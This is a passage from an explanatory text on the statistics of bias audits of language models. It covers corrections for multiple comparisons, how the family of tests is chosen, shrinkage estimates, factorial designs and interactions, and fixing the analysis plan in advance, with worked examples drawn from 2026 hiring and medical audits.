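The five models together made 600 decisions for each race, so a gap of 0.2 points is a single decision. The standard error is also about one decision in 600, which implies that changing the name altered almost nothing. This is good evidence about these 12 résumés but weak evidence about others, because Vohra and Ravikiran's analysis allows résumés to differ in strength but assumes the name matters equally for all of them. Even if no decision on 12 résumés depends on the name, up to 22 percent of similar résumés could still be sensitive to it.

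Such a small set could easily miss gaps of the size that Gao and colleagues found. Qwen3.5-397B is the only model in both audits. In the larger audit, a Black name raised its yes rate by 1.04 percentage points, but its answer changed in only 5.6 percent of pairs. With 120 decisions per race, a gap of that size is about one decision. The gap would not appear if none of the 12 résumés was near the model's threshold for a yes.

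The other models differ between the audits, and the gap varied widely between models in the larger audit. The prompts also differ. Gao and colleagues told the model to act as a hiring manager and gave it a real job posting, while Vohra and Ravikiran used a minimal instruction to decide whether to shortlist the application. Vohra and Ravikiran took their names from a set that Lukk had chosen so that survey respondents saw the groups as similarly competent and hardworking. Gao and colleagues did not match their names this way, so some of their gaps may come from associations other than race.

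The two results are therefore compatible. Gao and colleagues' estimates of the average effect of a name on yes-or-no hiring decisions deserve much more weight, because they cover thousands of postings. An auditor could test the remaining explanations by running Qwen3.5-397B on those postings with both sets of names. If the one-point gap persisted with the matched names, the most likely reason Vohra and Ravikiran did not find it would be their small number of résumés.

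## Testing many attributes at once

Many audits change far more than one detail. *Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology* describes an audit that used 100 invented clinic patients. Each patient had one version without personal details and 33 versions that each added different details, and ten models answered four questions about every version. Comparing each of the 33 versions with the plain one for every model and question requires 1,320 tests. If the details had no effect, about 66 tests would still be significant at the 5 percent level.

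The expected number of false positives is the number of tests with no real effect multiplied by the significance level. At the 0.05 level, if there are no real effects, that is 1.8 for the 36 contrasts that Vohra and Ravikiran planned, and about 69 for the 1,386 comparisons in Young and Matthews' second pain-management study. With 36 independent tests, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95^36, or 84 percent. An auditor who tests everything and reports only the significant results will therefore nearly always report a bias, even if none exists.

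### Three corrections on one list

Suppose an auditor tests five attributes of job applicants and gets p-values of 0.001 for race, 0.008 for age, 0.012 for disability, 0.030 for sex and 0.045 for religion. Each would be significant on its own. Three common corrections give different answers:

| Attribute | p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
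| Race | 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Age | 0.008 | 0.010 | 0.0125 | 0.020 |
| Disability | 0.012 | 0.010 | 0.0167 | 0.030 |
| Sex | 0.030 | 0.010 | 0.025 | 0.040 |
| Religion | 0.045 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| Significant results | | 2 | 3 | 5 |

The *Bonferroni* correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests and compares every p-value with the result. With five tests, the threshold is 0.01, and the chance of any false positive among them, called the *family-wise error rate*, is at most 5 percent.

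*Holm's* procedure compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/5. If it passes, the next smallest is compared with 0.05/4, then the next with 0.05/3, and so on until one fails. Disability passes its threshold of 0.0167, but sex fails at 0.025. The procedure stops there, so religion is not significant even though its p-value of 0.045 is below its own threshold. Holm's procedure controls the same error rate as Bonferroni's and never finds fewer significant results. The gain can be large when there are many comparisons. *More Than Just Style* (2026), a study of personality and model decisions, applies Holm's procedure to 48 comparisons. One p-value of 0.00046 becomes 0.0092 after correction, because only 20 comparisons remained. Bonferroni would have multiplied it by all 48, giving 0.022.

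*Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) describes how to use the *Benjamini–Hochberg* procedure to flag groups that a system may treat unfairly. The auditor sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank k whose p-value is at most k/m × 0.05, and flags everything up to that rank. Here the fifth p-value is below 0.05, so the auditor flags all five attributes. The procedure controls the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of false positives among the flagged results. If an audit flags 40 attributes, about two of them may be false positives, and the auditor can't tell which.

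Holm's procedure suits legal findings better than Benjamini–Hochberg, because a legal finding usually concerns one group and one system, and a false accusation is harmful. Benjamini–Hochberg gives weaker protection to any single finding, because strong results elsewhere on the list loosen the thresholds. Suppose the smallest of five p-values is 0.03, for sex, which fails because its threshold is 0.01. The auditor then adds 15 attributes that obviously should matter, such as having the required degree, and all 15 have tiny p-values. Sex now ranks 16th of 20, so its threshold rises to 0.04 and it passes on the same evidence.

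In an exploratory screen, a few false leads do little harm if someone checks them afterwards. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) recommends Benjamini–Hochberg for such screens because it misses fewer real effects. The correction removes a smaller share of significant results when many of them are strong. Blandfort and colleagues took models with no initial preference between two options and tested whether one extra cue in the prompt pushed them more easily in one direction than the other. For choices about whom to save from death, 60 of 135 results were significant before the correction and 58 after it. For a set of everyday dilemmas, 13 of 147 results were significant before the correction, about seven of which would be expected by chance alone, and 5 were significant after it.

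Correcting for multiple comparisons does not measure how large an effect is. In *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models*, three models changed some of their advice on dental X-rays when the prompt gave the patient's race or sex. The effects remained statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction, but the largest effect on any rating was less than 6 percent of one step on the scale.

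### Choosing the family

All three corrections depend on the family, the set of tests that the auditor corrects together. The 2026 audits drew its boundaries in very different places:

| Audit | Tests corrected together | Number | Correction | Threshold for the smallest p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, race | Models | 14 | Bonferroni | 0.0036 |
| Gao and colleagues, sex | Models | 13 | Bonferroni | 0.0038 (printed as 0.005) |
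| Yang and colleagues, medical advice | Four edits × three questions | 12 | Bonferroni | 0.0042 |
| Vohra and Ravikiran | Three domains × four groups × three formats | 36 | Benjamini–Hochberg | 0.0014 |
| Basu and Chakraborty | Ten fields × three kinds of swap × eleven models | 330 | Benjamini–Hochberg | 0.00015 |

Gao and colleagues' audit uses a significance threshold of 0.005 for sex, but the threshold should be 0.0038 (0.05/13). This mistake would matter only for a p-value between the two. The one result they report as losing significance after the correction, Gemma-4-31B's at p = 0.023, is not significant at either threshold.

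For race, their correction removes two of the ten significant gaps, those for Grok-4.1-fast (p = 0.019) and Gemini-2.5-flash (p = 0.041). Holm's procedure would remove the same two. Benjamini–Hochberg would keep the Grok-4.1-fast gap, which ranks ninth and falls below its threshold of 0.032, but remove the Gemini-2.5-flash gap, which ranks tenth and exceeds its threshold of 0.036.

Whether an audit can conclude that Gemini-2.5-flash "favours Black names" therefore depends on the audit's purpose. An employer who had already chosen that model would test it alone, and the p-value of 0.041 would be significant. A journalist who tests fourteen models and reports whichever ones show a gap has fourteen chances to find one. A sensible rule is to include in the family of tests every test that could have produced the headline.

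The choice of family can change a paper's conclusion. Vohra and Ravikiran estimated a small rating advantage for Black names in lending, with an interval that implies a p-value of about 0.002. That result fails in a family of 36 tests. If they had corrected each domain separately, the lending family would have had twelve tests and a threshold of 0.0042, and the result would have passed. The paper's headline that no contrast survives would then have been false, even though the data were the same. Young and Matthews' six surviving differences likewise were no longer significant once the family covered the whole study.

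*Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) puts unrelated protected attributes in separate families, on the grounds that evidence of racial bias should not become weaker because the auditor also looked at age. But each family then has its own 5 percent risk of at least one false positive. Yang and colleagues' results on medical advice come from 120 tests in ten families of twelve, with one family for each combination of two models and five measures. Ten independent families would have a 40 percent chance of at least one false positive, though these ten are not independent because the five measures describe the same answers. Only five tests were significant, all for one model and one edit, which added expressive words like "really" to the patient's account.

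A very large family of tests can leave an audit unable to detect anything. Basu and Chakraborty had ten vignettes for each combination of model, field and swap. Three flips out of ten are significant in a single test, but an isolated result in their family of 330 tests needs five. Four flips would be significant only if at least seven combinations had four or more. A model whose investment advice flipped at the audit's highest average rate, 22.6 percent, would produce five or more flips only about one time in twenty.

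Either side in a dispute can exploit the choice of which tests form a family. A vendor can hide a real effect by adding dozens of tests that nobody expects to be significant, and a critic can present every test as its own family. An auditor prevents both by writing down the family before seeing any results.

### Comparisons that share a reference

In the gastroenterology audit, every comparison uses the same plain version of each case. If that version gets too few yeses on one question because of sampling noise, all 33 personal details will seem to raise the yes rate on that question.

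Let v be the noise variance of each version's yes rate. A comparison between two versions then has variance 2v. Two comparisons with the same reference share that reference's noise, so their covariance is v and their correlation is v/2v, or one half. This correlation doesn't change the expected number of false positives, but it makes them tend to occur together and in the same direction. Eight significant results in one direction may look like overwhelming evidence even when they all come from noise in the reference's yes rate.

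Taking more draws of the reference version is a remedy that takes little extra computation. When k comparisons share a reference and sampling noise dominates, the most efficient plan is to draw the reference about √k times as often as each of the other versions, or nearly six times as often for 33 comparisons.

The Bonferroni and Holm guarantees hold however the tests are related, but both methods are slightly too strict when the tests are positively correlated. For five comparisons with a correlation of one half, a threshold of about 0.012, rather than Bonferroni's 0.010, would keep the family-wise error rate at 5 percent. The usual guarantee for Benjamini–Hochberg requires independent tests or certain forms of positive dependence. The *Benjamini–Yekutieli* variant works under any dependence, but divides every threshold by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m. For the five attributes above, the divisor is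 2.28, and the number of significant results falls from five to three.

Shuffling labels handles the dependence directly, without a formula for it:

1. Within each case, shuffle the version labels across all the draws, including those of the reference.
2. Recalculate every comparison, divide each by its standard error, and record only the largest value, ignoring its sign.
3. Repeat this about 2,000 times.
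4. Count a real comparison as significant if it exceeds 95 percent of the recorded maxima.

The shuffled comparisons share cases and a reference, as the real ones do, so they are correlated to the same extent. If two attributes are near duplicates, such as two ways of stating that a patient is poor, adding the second hardly raises the maxima, and little statistical power is lost. If the attributes are unrelated, the result is close to Bonferroni's. As with a single comparison, a claim about a wider population requires swapping whole cases instead. Each shuffle then picks a random half of the cases and reverses the signs of all the differences within each one.

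### Why the largest effect is usually too large

Suppose an auditor tests 20 attributes, each of which lowers the yes rate by one percentage point, and each estimate has a standard error of one point. The largest of the 20 estimates will average about 2.9 points, because it usually belongs to the attribute whose effect was most exaggerated by random error. Correcting for multiple tests makes the overestimate even larger among the attributes that pass. With 20 tests, the Bonferroni correction requires an estimate of at least 3.0 standard errors, so any attribute that passes will appear to have at least three times its true effect.

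Vohra and Ravikiran face this problem when they compare the effect of being first on a list with their largest demographic effect on rankings, 0.049 standard deviations. That effect is the largest of twelve noisy estimates, so its true size is probably smaller. Resampling the data to get an interval increases the overestimate, because it adds new noise before the largest estimate is picked again. They report that this pushed down every resampled value of the gap between the two effects, and the interval was lopsided, from −0.167 to +0.057 around an estimate of +0.045.

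A hierarchical model can correct the exaggeration. It treats the true effects of the attributes as draws from a common distribution with mean μ and variance τ². For an estimate with standard error s, the corrected value is:

shrunken effect = μ + [τ² / (τ² + s²)] × (estimate − μ)

In the example with 20 attributes, the true effects are all the same, so τ² is zero and every estimate moves to the overall mean of about one point. When the true effects differ and the estimates are precise, the fraction is close to 1 and the estimates change little.

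The main objection to shrinkage is that it can hide harm to a group. Suppose 29 groups are unaffected and the thirtieth loses six percentage points. The variance of the 30 true effects is about 1.2. With a standard error of one point, each estimate keeps 0.54 of its distance from the mean, so the estimated loss for the thirtieth group shrinks to about 3.3 points. If that group had few cases and a standard error of four points, its estimated loss would be about 0.6 points.

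Part of the objection is easier to answer in a model audit than in a survey of people, because the auditor can send as many cases for a small minority as for the majority. A group's size therefore need not limit the precision of its estimate. But extra cases help only by reducing s, and the assumption that effects follow a common bell-shaped distribution still pulls a true outlier's estimate toward the others. Shrunken estimates are useful for ranking attributes or predicting what a second audit would find. An auditor deciding whether to clear a model for a particular group should also look at the group's own estimate and interval.

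The auditor can avoid the assumption by screening all the attributes on one set of cases and testing only the strongest few on new cases. The new estimates don't tend to be too large, as long as the auditor doesn't average them with the old ones. The family of tests is also smaller. If the auditor screens 20 attributes and keeps two, the threshold for each is 0.025 instead of 0.0025.

In *LLM GerryMandering*, an audit of how models describe invented people in India, Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues (2026) tested 738 pairs of identities, such as transgender and heterosexual, for unusual treatment. Three pairs stood out in nearly every model, so they repeated the test on five models with 5,000 new invented people. All three pairs were significant again in all five models on answers to individual questions, but one pair did not reappear in one model on summary scores.

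### Factorial designs

A *factorial design* varies several attributes independently in the same case. With two races, two sexes and two ages, each résumé has eight versions. Sending all eight versions of 425 résumés takes 3,400 calls, the same as one audit with 1,700 pairs. Three separate audits of that size, one for each attribute, would take 10,200 calls. For each résumé, the auditor estimates the effect of race by subtracting the average of the four answers under white names from the average of the four under Black names. Grouping the same eight answers by sex or by age gives the effects of those attributes.

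The saving slightly reduces precision. With the mean floor of 8.7 percent and the spread of case-level effects assumed earlier, the estimated effect of each attribute has a standard error of 0.86 points, compared with 0.76 for 1,700 pairs, because 425 résumés cover less of the variation between cases.

A factorial design can also reveal an *interaction*, in which the effect of race depends on sex. Let δf be the effect of a Black name on decisions about women and δm its effect on decisions about men. The average effect is (δf + δm)/2 and the interaction is δf − δm. If the estimates of δf and δm are uncorrelated and each has variance V, the estimated average has variance V/2 and the estimated interaction has variance 2V, four times as much.

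In the main sample-size example, detecting an average effect of two points took about 1,700 pairs. Detecting a two-point interaction, such as a loss of three points for women and one for men, would take about 6,800. A one-point interaction, such as losses of 2.5 and 1.5 points, would take about 27,000. Pashley notes that social scientists who varied several attributes in past audits mostly analysed them in an exploratory way. Samples of the usual size are too small to support much more than that for interactions.

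Many audits use an easier test, which treats a combination of identities as special if it fares worse than each identity alone. A combination can pass this test without any interaction between the identities. For example, if a Black name lowers a score by three points and a woman's name lowers it by four, a Black woman's score falls by seven when the two effects add up.

Rahul and colleagues measured how often the usual test falsely detects interactions. They took real model answers about invented people and removed every interaction, keeping the separate effects of each identity. The test, which compares the data with copies whose identity labels have been shuffled, flagged an average of 66 of the 738 combinations per dataset, all of them false positives. Shuffling removes the separate effects along with the interactions, so any combination with two strong separate effects stands out.

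The replacement test predicts each person's answers by adding up the separate effects, then calculates the residuals. To build a comparison dataset, it keeps the predictions and randomly reverses the signs of the residuals, which cancels any interaction. It then records the largest departure from the sum across all 738 combinations, as in the procedure above. The test flagged an average of 0.09 false combinations per dataset. It found 22 interactions per model in the real answers of thirteen open-weight models, while the usual test found 52. Only about nine per model appeared in both lists.

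The new method is not perfectly calibrated. It gave at least one false positive in 8.7 percent of the synthetic datasets, and in 20 percent when the researchers rounded the answers to whole points on a questionnaire scale. Rounding alone can create an interaction. If two identities each add one point to a rating of 4 on a scale that ends at 5, the two together can still add only one point.

For yes-or-no decisions too, whether there is an interaction can depend on the scale. The name that halved everyone's odds in the earlier example lowered a yes rate of 50 percent by 16.7 points and a yes rate of 95 percent by 4.5 points. If women started at the lower rate and men at the higher one, the auditor would find an interaction of 12 percentage points but none in log odds. The auditor should choose the scale beforehand, and percentage points are better if the question is how many people lose an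 interview.

Broad searches also leave some combinations untested. Rahul and colleagues excluded combinations with fewer than 50 people, which removed 47 combinations of caste and social class. They then tested caste and class directly, using four versions of the same invented person that differed only in those two attributes, and found an interaction in twelve of the thirteen models. An auditor with a particular combination in mind should test it this way from the start. A hierarchical method that is standard in health research did not prevent false alarms either. In a trial on 30 synthetic datasets with rounded answers and no planted interactions, it flagged at least one interaction in 29.

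### Fixing the rules in advance

The simplest protection against false positives is to name one primary contrast before collecting data. The auditor tests that contrast at the full 5 percent significance level and treats everything else as secondary. The primary contrast should be one that the audit has the power to detect. Vohra and Ravikiran chose an interaction, which is partly why their interval was too wide to exclude the reversal they were looking for.

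An auditor with several important questions can order them in the audit plan and test each in turn at the 5 percent level, stopping at the first result that is not significant. This also keeps the family-wise error rate at 5 percent. If the plan had listed the five attributes above in that order, all five would be declared significant, but none would be if it had started with an attribute whose p-value was 0.2, because testing would have stopped there.

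The plan should also state when data collection ends. Testing once halfway and once at the end, both at the 5 percent level, raises the false positive rate to about 8 percent, and more interim tests raise it further. *O'Brien–Fleming* boundaries keep the overall rate at 5 percent by making the early test very strict. With two tests, the p-value thresholds are about 0.005 and 0.048, so an auditor can stop halfway if the evidence is very strong and otherwise loses little power in the final test.

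*Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) uses these boundaries to screen many candidate attributes in hiring, loan and university admission decisions. It also drops attributes that are unlikely to become significant. Together, the two rules cut model calls by about a third without raising the family-wise error rate. The screen found already known effects of race and sex, as well as effects that manual analysis had not covered, including those of fluency in Spanish and the formality of the writing.

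Vohra and Ravikiran added their 600 hiring lists because an earlier result was inconclusive. They kept the extension out of the family of 36 and reported the old, new and combined results separately. The combined estimate includes the data that prompted the extension, so its interval is not quite what it would be for a sample of fixed size. The estimate from the new lists alone does not have this problem. It puts Black names 0.005 positions ahead, with an interval from 0.054 behind to 0.064 ahead, entirely within the margin of 0.067.
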